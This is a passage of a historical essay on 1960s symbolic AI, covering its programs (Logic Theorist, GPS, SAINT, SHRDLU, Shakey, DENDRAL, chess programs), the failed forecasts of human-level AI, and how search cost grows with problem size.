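# Warning signs in the 1960s AI boom, and whether 2020s AI shows them

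## What 1960s AI researchers built and forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in 1956. Over the next 15 years, a few laboratories wrote programs that proved textbook theorems, solved puzzles, played checkers and chess, and discussed toy blocks in typed English. Some leading researchers took these results as evidence that machines would match human intelligence within a generation, and several gave dates, which passed without such machines appearing. The methods failed on larger problems, and by the mid-1970s most people in the field had begun to see how hard the task was.

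### Symbolic AI, search and heuristics

The main approach of the period was symbolic AI, in which programs reason by manipulating explicit symbols under rules that people write. A symbol could stand for a logical formula, a chess piece or a word. This was a new use for computers, which engineers had built to do arithmetic. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who led the work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, later won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. The citation accompanying their 1976 lecture credits them with helping to develop the idea of the computer as a manipulator of symbols as well as numbers.

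Most of the programs worked by search, generating possible sequences of steps and checking where they led. In one puzzle that the Carnegie group's programs solved, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A program can record each situation as a list of who is on which bank. It then generates every possible crossing, discards those that break the rule, and continues from the rest until everyone is across.

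*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), a survey of the young field by Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), noted that all such problems are trivial in one sense, because blind search will eventually find any solution that exists. But for any problem worth the name, Minsky wrote, it takes far too long. The average number of options at each step is called the branching factor. If every step has ten options, a six-step problem has a million possible sequences, and each further step multiplies that number by ten. When the number of possibilities grows exponentially or faster, computer scientists call it a combinatorial explosion.

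The remedy was the heuristic, a rule of thumb that reduces search by suggesting which possibilities to examine first or skip. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) describes how Newell learned the idea as a physics undergraduate in the classes of the mathematician George Polya, whose book *How to Solve It* taught people heuristic reasoning. In the river puzzle, a sensible heuristic is to prefer crossings that leave more people on the far bank. It helps for a while and then misleads, because at one point two people have to come back. Minsky excused a heuristic program for failing on some problems, as long as it worked well on a variety of them.

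Researchers also kept problems small by working in domains with complete rules, like chess and geometry. For language, vision and robots, they built small artificial settings called microworlds, such as a table of coloured blocks, in which the designer specified every object and rule in advance.

### From Dartmouth to 1973

Four people organised the Dartmouth workshop: Minsky, the mathematician John McCarthy, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Their 1955 proposal rested on a conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They thought that ten carefully chosen people could, in one summer, make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including using language and forming concepts. In *AI prediction case study 1* (2013), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh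 found the full proposal fairly sober, even though that forecast sounds reckless now. The organisers broke the problem into parts and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient.

A few institutions did most of the work that followed. At Carnegie, Newell and Simon worked with J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. They built a theorem prover called the Logic Theorist and then the more ambitious General Problem Solver. Arthur Samuel's checkers program and Herbert Gelernter's geometry prover ran on IBM machines. Minsky's group at MIT received money from the Army, Navy and Air Force. McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963. According to a later book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, its aim was to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. The separate Stanford Research Institute, nearby, built Shakey, a wheeled robot that had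 a camera and pushed blocks around a few rooms.

In 1966 a US advisory committee criticised machine translation so heavily that the government cancelled funding for it. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved limits on simple neural networks, a rival approach that learns by adjusting connections between simple units, and funding for that work dwindled too. In 1973 the Lighthill report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and at about the same time the US defence research agency reduced its own spending. Not all historians treat 1973 as a collapse. Nils Nilsson, one of Shakey's builders, counted the decade from about 1975 as boom years, though he meant a boom in narrow "expert systems" for business and science. By then, few experts still talked of human-level machines as a medium-term prospect.

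### The forecasts

The best-known forecasts come from an after-dinner speech that Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He and Newell wrote the text together (Simon and Newell, 1958, *Heuristic Problem Solving*). The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reprinted its four predictions, along with a shorter-range one by Gelernter, in a hostile paper for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Muehlhauser (2016) is the most careful guide to the forecasts of Minsky and the British mathematician I. J. Good. He tracked down the original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker.

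| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | 1967 | Thirty years late: IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | No agreed test |
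| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about programs | 1967 | Missed |
| Good, 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Gelernter, 1960 | Machines "will be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence" | 1963 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, and an "explosive development in science" | 1978 | Missed |
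| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation" the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | 1990s | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | 1984–2004 | Missed |

These forecasts differ in how much anyone could learn from them at the time. Gelernter's was the most useful because it was specific and fell due quickly. He claimed that hardly any expert would dispute it, and argued that the doubters had just been wrong, since the dominant opinion three years earlier had been that his geometry program would not exist by 1960. By 1965 Dreyfus could already call the prediction totally discredited. The music forecast was the least useful. Simon told his audience that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing and that a competent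 judge found the results interesting, so a generous scorer could have counted the forecast as nearly fulfilled when he made it.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, so the failure of symbolic programs did not directly undercut his reasoning. But between 1962 and 1970, he moved his central guess for its arrival from 1978 to 1994.

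Minsky grew more confident as the decade went on. In 1961, at 33, he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime." By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. In 1982, according to American Heritage (2001), he called AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

Other informed people were more cautious. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the brain at most things, but wrote that existing programs rivalled people only "in restricted areas". He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps fifteen years in which people and computers would work best as partners, though he added that it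 might be ten or 500.

### Two quotations that mislead

Popular histories often make the optimists sound more extreme than they were. The usual example is Simon's statement that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". American Heritage printed it without context and dated it to around 1967, but it comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. The surrounding argument is about comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it. A manager who types faster than any secretary is still better off managing. Simon reasoned that people would likewise keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage. He listed work on rough terrain, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving with no set procedure.

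Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that the predictions about work in Simon's essay have held up remarkably well. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was describing human-level AI at all, but the forecast was wrong even in context. Simon began the disputed sentence with "technologically", meaning that machines would be *able* to do any human job, even where it did not pay to use them. That was still a bold forecast of what machines could do by 1980.

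The second quotation should come off the list. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran Darrach's feature on the robot Shakey, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, which quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied the remark as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot and spent a lot of time with the reporter, said that his team never demonstrated anything for him, and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Other errors also make the article hard to trust. It says Shakey was nearly ready to spend months roaming the moon, when by one historian's account the robot could barely manage a straight corridor, and it calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

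Minsky's later account of his own views should also be treated with caution. In a 1990s interview, he recalled having believed that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, a line he credited to McCarthy. But the earliest trace Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing it dates from 1981, and the estimate fits poorly with what Minsky published in 1967. The 1967 passage is better evidence of what he believed at the time.

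Press coverage also dropped some of the researchers' qualifiers. Minsky had written in his survey of an era "strongly influenced, and quite possibly dominated," by problem-solving machines. In October 1964, *Fortune* told business readers that researchers foresaw an era "dominated" by such machines, as Kahn (2024) recounts in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*.

### Why the inference looked sound

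In passages of the speech reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist (2020), Simon acknowledged that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". He mentioned one that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, the Logic Theorist, a program that designed small electric motors, and another that played a fair game of checkers. From these few examples, he forecast a "visible future" in which machines could handle the whole range of problems that the human mind had tackled.

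Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist of that generation, and the historian Pamela McCorduck later wrote that the early AI researchers thought "certain great, underlying principles" governed all intelligent behaviour. The researchers believed they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. On that view, a chess program or a theorem prover was a sample of intelligence in general, so its narrowness hardly mattered.

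The optimists also believed that harder tasks differed from easier ones only in degree. That wording comes from Dreyfus, an opponent, but they said much the same themselves. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the extra problem-solving power they needed. Good argued similarly that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, the equivalent of a human baby would cost many times more, and the equivalent of a baby Newton only a few per cent more than that.

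Experience seemed to support the researchers' optimism. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, so there was no obvious reason to expect trouble with things that any child manages, such as understanding a sentence. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop had spent their careers turning messy problems into simple models that worked, and they expected to do it again. Armstrong and colleagues think a dispassionate observer in 1955 could have agreed with the organisers. But that observer could just as plausibly have suspected that the early successes were the easy ones. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, and anyone who expected intelligence from such machines was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence.

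Researchers could make these forecasts while knowing about combinatorial explosion. Minsky described the problem plainly in 1961 and said that faster hardware alone would not solve it. The optimists expected that, as problems grew, researchers would keep finding heuristics, or rules of thumb, good enough to limit the search, and that the same few principles would work in one field after another. People could check those expectations while the forecasts were still open. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell turned after the first burst of programs to the limitations that kept them from becoming a general theory of mind.

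Failures look obvious in hindsight, so a fair test should use only what people could have known at the time. A warning sign here means evidence, available when a forecast is made, that the forecast is less likely to come true. Which facts available before 1973 should have lowered confidence in these forecasts?

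## Demonstrations in microworlds and attempts to enlarge them

The forecasters' main evidence was a handful of working programs. The strength of that evidence depends on how small each program's world was, how much its programmers had put in by hand, and how it handled bigger problems. Press reports mostly left out these details, but anyone willing to read the technical papers could have found most of them at the time.

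### Proving theorems in logic

The Logic Theorist tried to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The theorems came from the propositional calculus, the logic of whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program the axioms, the rules of inference and a few methods for working backwards from a theorem to something already proved. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. In most of the 14 failures it ran out of time or memory. It took 12 minutes to prove one short theorem, and it stopped after 23 minutes without proving another.

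In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for an IBM 704 that used no heuristics. As he reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, it proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, most of which it spent reading the input and printing the proofs. The theorem that had taken 12 minutes took Wang's program about three seconds.

That theorem states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. Wang's program writes it as a line with an arrow in the middle. The line holds if, whenever everything on the left is true, at least one thing on the right is true too. The program then removes the logical words one at a time, always starting with the leftmost:

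1. The line starts with "not (P or Q)" on the left and "not P" on the right.
2. Removing a "not" moves its statement to the other side. The left is now empty, and the right holds "not P" and "P or Q".
3. Removing the next "not" moves P to the left. The right holds "P or Q".
4. On the right, "P or Q" splits into P and Q. P now stands on both sides, so the line must hold, and the theorem is proved.

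Each step leaves fewer logical words, so the process must end, and the program never chooses between options. If it reaches a line where no letter appears on both sides, it has found a counterexample. Wang's faster computer accounted for only part of the difference. Newell, Shaw and Simon knew of one theorem among the 52 that the Logic Theorist could not prove no matter how long it ran.

Wang expected people to call the comparison unfair, and they had reason to. According to *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), Newell, Shaw and Simon built their program to learn how it is possible to solve difficult problems. They wanted to study heuristics and deliberately avoided the standard mechanical tests. They also pointed out that one automatic procedure would need thousands of years to prove the theorem above. Wang answered that they had chosen a particularly inefficient procedure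 for comparison. He was right about this, and it matters for the forecasts. The Logic Theorist showed that heuristic search could find proofs, but not that these proofs required it, so its success was little evidence of how heuristics would do on theorems that did require it.

The theorems in *Principia* also turned out to be easier to prove than the book's reputation suggested. Its next five chapters contain more than 150 theorems that use "all" and "some", and no mechanical procedure can settle every statement of that kind. Wang was surprised to find that all of the book's examples fell into a class that a simple procedure can settle. An unfinished version of his program proved about 85% of them in an hour. By July 1960, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*, he had told an audience that a newer machine proved 376 of the book's theorems in nine minutes,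 after he spent seven hours putting them into code.

Another of Wang's programs is directly relevant to the forecast that a computer would discover an important new theorem by 1967. It generated its own propositions, tested about 14,000 of them in an hour and stored about 1,000 as nontrivial theorems. Wang called the result disappointing because his crude rules for recognising triviality let too many through. Programs could prove propositions quickly, but none could identify which were worth proving. Wang still thought that work like his could lead to difficult new theorems in the "not too remote future".

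### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon designed the General Problem Solver (GPS) to keep the method of solving problems separate from knowledge of any one subject. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* lists what a person had to give it: the possible states of the problem, the operators that change one state into another, a way of detecting differences between states, and a table connecting each difference to operators that might reduce it. GPS compared the current state with the goal, looked up an operator for the difference it found, and tried to apply it. If something prevented GPS from applying the operator, it treated removing the obstacle as a new, smaller problem.

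Newell's *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963), written for the Air Force, describes a version of the program that handled two kinds of task, logic and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. George Ernst then studied how general the program could become. He and Newell described the difficulties of representing different problems in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967), and gave the full results in their book *GPS* (1969). Their revised program solved eleven kinds of problem, including simple integration, sentence parsing, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

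Extending GPS to new kinds of task was one of the few real tests of generality in the period, and it succeeded in a limited sense. GPS went from two kinds of task to eleven, but the tasks were all easy, and someone had to work out a suitable description of each one first. For the Tower of Hanoi, that description could rank the differences so that GPS always dealt with the largest misplaced disc before the smaller ones. The program then went straight to the solution, but the person who chose the ranking had already seen how the puzzle works.

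In December 1962 Newell published a paper on the organisation of GPS, the Logic Theorist and the chess program. He listed a series of problems and admitted that most remained at least partly unsolved. Even Dreyfus, a critic of the field, praised the paper's candour. Newell had therefore publicly warned of problems with his own work five years before the forecasts in the 1957 speech fell due.

### From SAINT to SIN

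James Slagle wrote SAINT for his 1961 doctoral thesis at MIT, *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus*. Integration means finding a function from its rate of change. First-year students learn a table of standard answers and a set of tricks for turning other problems into those in the table. Slagle gave SAINT both, and it searched for a sequence of tricks that would work, usually trying the simplest-looking subproblem first. It solved 84 of 86 problems, many from MIT examinations, in an average of 2.4 minutes each.

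SAINT's statistics suggest that it needed little search to solve first-year calculus problems. Lecture slides from MIT (2019) give an average search depth of about three steps, with about one unused branch per problem. On average, only about one rule applied to any given expression. Yet people often cite SAINT as a triumph of search, and one set of MIT course slides describes its "extensive search and backtracking". Because first-year calculus rarely offered SAINT many choices, its success was poor evidence about problems that do.

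Six years later Joel Moses, also at MIT, judged SAINT too weak for practical use and wrote a program called SIN, which relied on more mathematics and less search (Moses 1967, *Symbolic Integration*). SIN first tried a quick method that solved about half of SAINT's problems by itself. The method works when one part of an expression is a constant multiple of the derivative of another part. For example, in *x* times *e* to the power *x*², the derivative of *x*² is 2*x*, so the integral is half of *e* to the power *x*². Harder problems went on to later stages.

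SIN solved all 86 problems. Moses warned that most of the roughly hundredfold difference between its published times and SAINT's came from the way the computer ran the two programs. Under equal conditions, SIN was only about three times as fast. The more important improvement was in range. SIN could show that some integrals have no answer in ordinary functions. After what Moses called "some prodding", it also solved eleven fairly difficult problems that a physicist had worked out with a table of integrals, and found minor errors in the physicist's answers.

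Knowledge could replace search in specific problems, such as integrating the fourth power of the cotangent. One natural substitution produces a fraction that SAINT could not integrate, so SAINT also needed a second substitution and had to search between the two. SIN included a package, written by other researchers, that integrated such fractions, so either substitution worked and no search was needed. Moses's work later contributed to Macsyma, an algebra system that scientists used for years.

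Moses wrote that AI researchers had lately avoided complex subjects and concentrated on general mechanisms, which they tested on "toy problems" that needed strikingly little knowledge. He said one recent thesis seemed to treat putting much knowledge of a subject into a program as a kind of cheating. This warning was unusually clear, and it appeared in a thesis that Minsky supervised at his own laboratory, the same year he predicted that AI would be solved within a generation. Moses's own program, SIN, successfully extended an earlier program, but only within calculus, and the knowledge that made this possible was of no use for anything else.

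### Algebra stories and toy blocks

Programs that handled English impressed people more, because understanding a sentence seems to require understanding what it is about. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, a 1964 MIT thesis project, solved algebra word problems like those in school textbooks. In one of them, Tom runs 45 advertisements, and the number of customers he gets is twice the square of 20 per cent of that number. STUDENT correctly calculated that he gets 162 customers.

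Bobrow's program STUDENT solved a word problem about customers and advertisements without any information about either. Bobrow had supplied a small set of sentence patterns, which the program used to cut the text into phrases. It then treated "the number of customers Tom gets" as the name of an unknown quantity and solved the resulting equations. He had also stored a few facts, such as that distance equals speed multiplied by time. The method worked as long as the writer stayed within the patterns. Bobrow pointed out that STUDENT would read "the number of times I went to the movies" as one quantity multiplied by another, because it always treated "times" as multiplication.

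Eugene Charniak's CARPS (1968) extended the approach to calculus problems about rates of change and solved 14 of them. In an abstract from the first international AI conference, held in Washington in May 1969 (preserved by HOPL, an online history of programming languages), researchers concluded that a computer would need a store of information similar to a human reader's to understand any body of literature. They said the main problems ahead were collecting, storing and using that information. STUDENT had avoided those problems because almost nothing matters in textbook story problems except the numbers.

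Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, finished at MIT around 1970, went much further. A person typed English sentences, and the program moved blocks and pyramids around a table that existed only on a computer display. It could answer questions about the scene and explain why it had done something. Winograd's published conversation opens with the command "Pick up a big red block", which the program carried out in four stages:

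1. The parser identified a command, with "pick up" as the verb and "a big red block" as its object. The dictionary held a few hundred words, mostly with only the meanings that suited the table, so "block" could not refer to a street or an obstacle.
2. The program turned the phrase into a query: find something that is a block, is red and is big. Its database recorded the shape, colour, size and position of every object, and the query returned one that fitted.
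3. To pick up the block, the simulated hand had to grasp it, and for that its top had to be clear. A green block was standing on it. The program therefore made a subgoal of moving the green block, found a free space for it, put it there, and then lifted the red one.
4. The program printed "OK".

Of these stages, parsing depended least on the small world. Winograd's grammar covered a good deal of ordinary English, and much of it would have applied to other subjects, but the program also used the database to settle ambiguous phrases by checking which reading matched the scene. Finding the block depended on a complete list. If SHRDLU found no other big red block, there was none, whereas a robot in a kitchen cannot conclude that there is no salt just because it has no record of any. Planning depended on a few simple actions with exact effects. Nothing on the table moved unless the program moved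 it, and the hand never dropped anything, so the program could safely print "OK" without checking that the hand held the block.

Neither Winograd nor anyone else turned SHRDLU into a program that could discuss ordinary life. In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, Winograd described how much of the effect came from preparation. He recalled working through the famous conversation line by line. The program had some chance of answering a new question close to one of those, but nobody had tried to make it reliable enough to hand over to a user, and the pressure was for something he could demonstrate. He had already questioned the approach itself in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), where he and Fernando Flores argued that such programs work only inside a domain that a designer has already divided into objects and properties, and that ordinary language depends on a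 background nobody can write out in full.

### The case for microworlds

Minsky and Papert knew that the blocks were unrealistic. In a research proposal for 1970–71, they called a microworld a "fairyland" so simplified that almost any statement about it would be false of the real world. They still planned to put a large share of their laboratory's effort into building a collection of such worlds. They argued that a simple model can suggest ideas and make predictions, and that the skill lies in using it without mistaking it for the truth.

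Studying microworlds is a reasonable way to do science. Physicists learned much from frictionless planes, and geneticists from fruit flies. McCarthy defended research on chess on similar grounds in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his response to the Lighthill report. He cited a Soviet computer scientist's description of the game as the fruit fly of AI. He thought researchers should choose an experimental domain because it tests whether their ways of representing information and solving problems are adequate.

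But a physicist who leaves out friction knows roughly what is missing and can add it back as another term in the equation. SHRDLU's designers left out incomplete information, unexpected events, words with many meanings and most of what adults know, and they had no equivalent way to add them back. The argument for microworlds justified studying blocks, but it didn't support predicting a date for human-level AI, because that requires some idea of how much work lies between the model and the real world.

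Shakey, a wheeled robot developed at the Stanford Research Institute from 1966 to 1972, brought back some of the difficulties that microworlds left out. Its wheels slipped and its camera made mistakes, so its software had to check whether a plan was still on course. In other respects, its builders simplified the world to fit the model. Shakey operated in a few rooms with plain walls, dark baseboards that made the edges easy to find, and large, simple blocks. For its planning program, STRIPS, the researchers wrote out every action by hand, with the conditions it required and the facts it would make true or false. For instance, to push a box through a doorway, the robot had to be next to the box, and afterwards the box was in the next room and no longer in the first.

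Later work at the institute made planning more efficient. In 1973 Earl Sacerdoti described ABSTRIPS, which could find longer plans because it settled the most important conditions first and filled in the details afterwards. The test problems still came from rooms like Shakey's, so the researchers did not have to deal with furniture, people or clutter.

### Chess from 1956 to 1973

Chess gives the best record of progress, because the rules stayed the same and programs could play people. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that beat a beginner on a six-by-six board without bishops. A year later Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games" on the full board. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described their more elaborate program as good in the opening, but admitted that it still had faults and that they could not yet say much about its behaviour.

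The philosopher Michael Scriven soon asserted that machines could already play a good game of chess. Dreyfus found that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. In a later article, Simon announced a program that could find brilliant winning combinations, but it considered only attacks in which every move gives check, which leaves the opponent few legal replies and makes the search far smaller. In 1965, the only improvement Dreyfus could see over the previous nine years was that machines now played on a full-sized board, though badly.

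This was a fair description of the previous nine years, but it was wrong about the next few. At MIT, Richard Greenblatt and his colleagues gave their program, Mac Hack, dozens of rules for choosing which moves to examine. In 1967 it beat Dreyfus, entered human tournaments in Massachusetts and reached the level of an ordinary club player. A program from Northwestern University won the US computer championship every year from 1970 to 1973, and by then even the Lighthill report put the best programs at "experienced amateur" level.

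McCarthy attributed part of the improvement to later chess programs putting more effort into choosing which lines of play to examine, often with simpler judgments of the final positions. The first chess programmers had assumed, as Lighthill still did, that the skill lay in judging positions, but experience showed that programs more often went wrong because they had never examined the right line. McCarthy thought that master-level play would also require programs to recognise patterns as strong players do, and he had bet £250 that programs would do better by 1978.

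The 1957 forecast still failed, since an ordinary club player is far weaker than the world champion. But this progress shows how quickly a plateau can end. Someone who had treated nine flat years as proof of a permanent limit would have been wrong within two years, long before the eventual success of chess computers.

### DENDRAL

DENDRAL is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that small worlds and hand-supplied knowledge were the problem. Edward Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and their colleagues began it at Stanford in 1965 to help chemists identify molecules. It used data from a mass spectrometer, which breaks a substance into fragments and records their masses. DENDRAL generated structures that had the right chemical formula, used what chemists knew about how molecules break to rule most of them out, then predicted spectra for the rest and compared them with the recorded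 one.

One of its rules concerned ketones, in which a carbon atom with an oxygen attached sits between two other carbon atoms. These molecules tend to break on one side or the other of that group. Both main fragments include the carbon and oxygen, which together weigh 28 units, so the fragments' masses add up to the mass of the molecule plus 28. If the spectrum contained strong peaks that fit this pattern, along with certain others, the molecule was probably a ketone, and the program could drop every structure that wasn't a ketone.

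Chemists and programmers had to supply such rules one family of compounds at a time. They moved from ketones to ethers and amines, and by 1972 had applied DENDRAL to estrogens, which are far more complicated. They published the results in chemistry journals, whose readers had no particular interest in AI. Lighthill was disappointed that programs needed so much detailed knowledge of their subjects. McCarthy replied that Lighthill had missed the main difficulty, which was finding ways to represent knowledge in a computer at all, and he counted DENDRAL as a genuine application of AI.

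DENDRAL's domain was at least as narrow as SHRDLU's, but it was a real one. Chemists have to identify unknown samples from their spectra, as DENDRAL did, while nobody has the problem that SHRDLU addressed. SIN's domain was also real, since the integrals it solved are the same for a physicist as for a computer. DENDRAL and SIN could therefore be useful within their narrow fields, whereas the value of SHRDLU and Shakey depended on extending their methods to a larger world.

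### What a demonstration can show

A working program proves that a method is enough for a particular task under certain conditions. That can be important, as when the Logic Theorist refuted the claim that no machine could find a proof. But a single success doesn't show how often the program fails on problems its author did not choose, how much of the solution the author put into the problem description, or how the effort grows with the size of the problem.

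McCarthy complained that much AI research had what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone would program a computer to do something no computer had done before, then write a paper reporting that it had. Such papers often didn't explain clearly how the program worked or which intellectual mechanism was responsible. He gave the example of a newsletter that printed the scores of games from a computer chess tournament as if the players were people and nobody could look inside them. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, what kind of position had caused the mistake, and how a later program could recognise such positions.

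MATER, a program by Simon and George Baylor, searched for forced checkmates in chess and sometimes ran out of memory. Moses reported that a colleague, Henneman, had traced some of these failures to the order in which the program stored moves with equally few replies. A slight change would have let it solve some of the problems it had failed on. A reader who saw only a list of MATER's successes and failures could easily have mistaken this bookkeeping fault for a limit of heuristic search.

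Readers also overrated some results. The cyberneticist W. R. Ashby praised Gelernter's geometry program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem, one of the first in Euclid, was that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Dreyfus traced the "new" proof to Pappus, who wrote in about AD 300. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, suggests a more general reason why such results looked important. Symbolic programs could do things that people find hard, such as logic, with relatively little computation, while neural networks needed a great deal just to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. Most researchers assumed that logic was the more important part of intelligence, so they took the symbolic results as a sign that the hardest part was nearly done.

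### Three different signs

Critics of these programs often combine three complaints: that the setting was restricted, that people had supplied the knowledge by hand, and that performance did not improve from year to year. Assessing each complaint separately gives a different view of the record.

| Work | Restricted setting | Supplied by hand | Improvement by 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems in logic | Elementary logic from one book | Axioms, rules and methods | Large by 1958, through a different method |
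| GPS | Puzzles and small formal tasks | States, operators and differences | From two kinds of task to eleven, all easy |
| Integration | First-year calculus | Standard integrals and tricks | Large by 1967 |
| Story problems | Textbook algebra | Sentence patterns and a few facts | Small |
| SHRDLU | Simulated blocks on a table | Grammar, word meanings and every object | None beyond the blocks |
| Shakey | A few prepared rooms | Every action and its effects | Longer plans in similar rooms |
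| Chess | One game, at first on a smaller board | Rules for choosing moves and judging positions | Little until 1965, then club level |
| DENDRAL | Certain families of molecules | Chemists' rules | Steady, one family at a time |

Every program in the table, including the ones that succeeded, had a restricted setting and a good deal of hand-supplied knowledge, so an observer could not have used either fact to predict which work would last. A restricted setting was a warning when it was a simplified stand-in for the task people cared about, as with SHRDLU, and much less of a warning when it was the task itself, as with DENDRAL. Because knowledge was supplied by hand, each new subject took a lot of work. This made forecasts of general intelligence much less credible, but it hardly reduced a tool's usefulness to chemists.

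A lack of improvement was the most direct evidence of trouble, but showing it required repeated measurements on the same task, which were rare outside chess. Such evidence could also go out of date quickly, as Dreyfus discovered. It was most useful for testing forecasts with near deadlines. By 1965, with two years left, neither the chess forecast nor the theorem forecast was anywhere near coming true.

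Minsky's 1967 forecast covered a generation, so a few years of slow progress was only weak evidence against it. But the forecast also assumed that a few general principles would carry over from one field to the next, and it should have counted against the forecast that improvements in one field did not help in others. The mathematics that made SIN better than SAINT did not improve chess programs, and chemists' rules did not help programs solve story problems. GPS was the most serious attempt to test the assumption, and after twelve years it could handle eleven kinds of easy problem, each of which a person had to prepare.

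## How search grows with problem size

The forecasters assumed that better heuristics and faster machines would make larger problems solvable. Anyone could have checked part of that assumption by hand, because a short formula gives the amount of computation a search needs.

A program that has *b* options at each step and looks *d* steps ahead reaches about *b*ᵈ positions. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and programmers count depth in half-moves, each of which is one move by one side. Looking four half-moves ahead gives 35⁴, or about 1.5 million positions. Looking six ahead gives about 1.8 billion. At a thousand positions a second, the shorter search takes 25 minutes and the longer one takes three weeks.

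The same arithmetic shows how much a faster computer helps. A machine a thousand times faster can examine a thousand times as many positions, but looking two half-moves further ahead, one by each side, multiplies the number of positions by 35 × 35, or 1,225. The extra speed therefore adds slightly less than two half-moves to the search. According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, computing power doubled about every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 32 over the ten years that Simon allowed for a computer to become chess champion, enough to search about one half-move further. For the forecast to come true, nearly all the improvement would have to come from new ideas.

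### What a good heuristic does

A heuristic reduces *b* without changing the formula. Computer scientists call the reduced number the effective branching factor, which is the number of options per step that would produce the same total if the program tried every one. Bernstein's 1957 chess program considered only seven plausible moves at each step, so looking four half-moves ahead meant examining 7⁴, or 2,401, positions instead of 1.5 million. But the program could not find the best move if it was not among those seven, however long it searched.

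Another method, called alpha-beta, saves work without that risk. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then tries a second move and finds that the opponent's first reply wins a rook for nothing. It can drop the second move at once, because the other replies can't make it any better. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits the idea to Newell and Simon and, independently, to McCarthy, Samuel and the Soviet programmer Alexander Brudno. The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it always tries the best one first, the effective branching factor falls from 35 to about 6, the square root of 35. Heuristics are safer in this role, because a bad guess about which move to try first slows the search but doesn't change the answer.

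| Game and method | Positions, four half-moves | Positions, six half-moves | Extra half-moves from a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, about 250 legal moves | 3.9 billion | 244 trillion | 1.3 |
| Chess, all 35 legal moves | 1.5 million | 1.8 billion | 1.9 |
| Chess, seven plausible moves | 2,401 | 117,649 | 3.5 |
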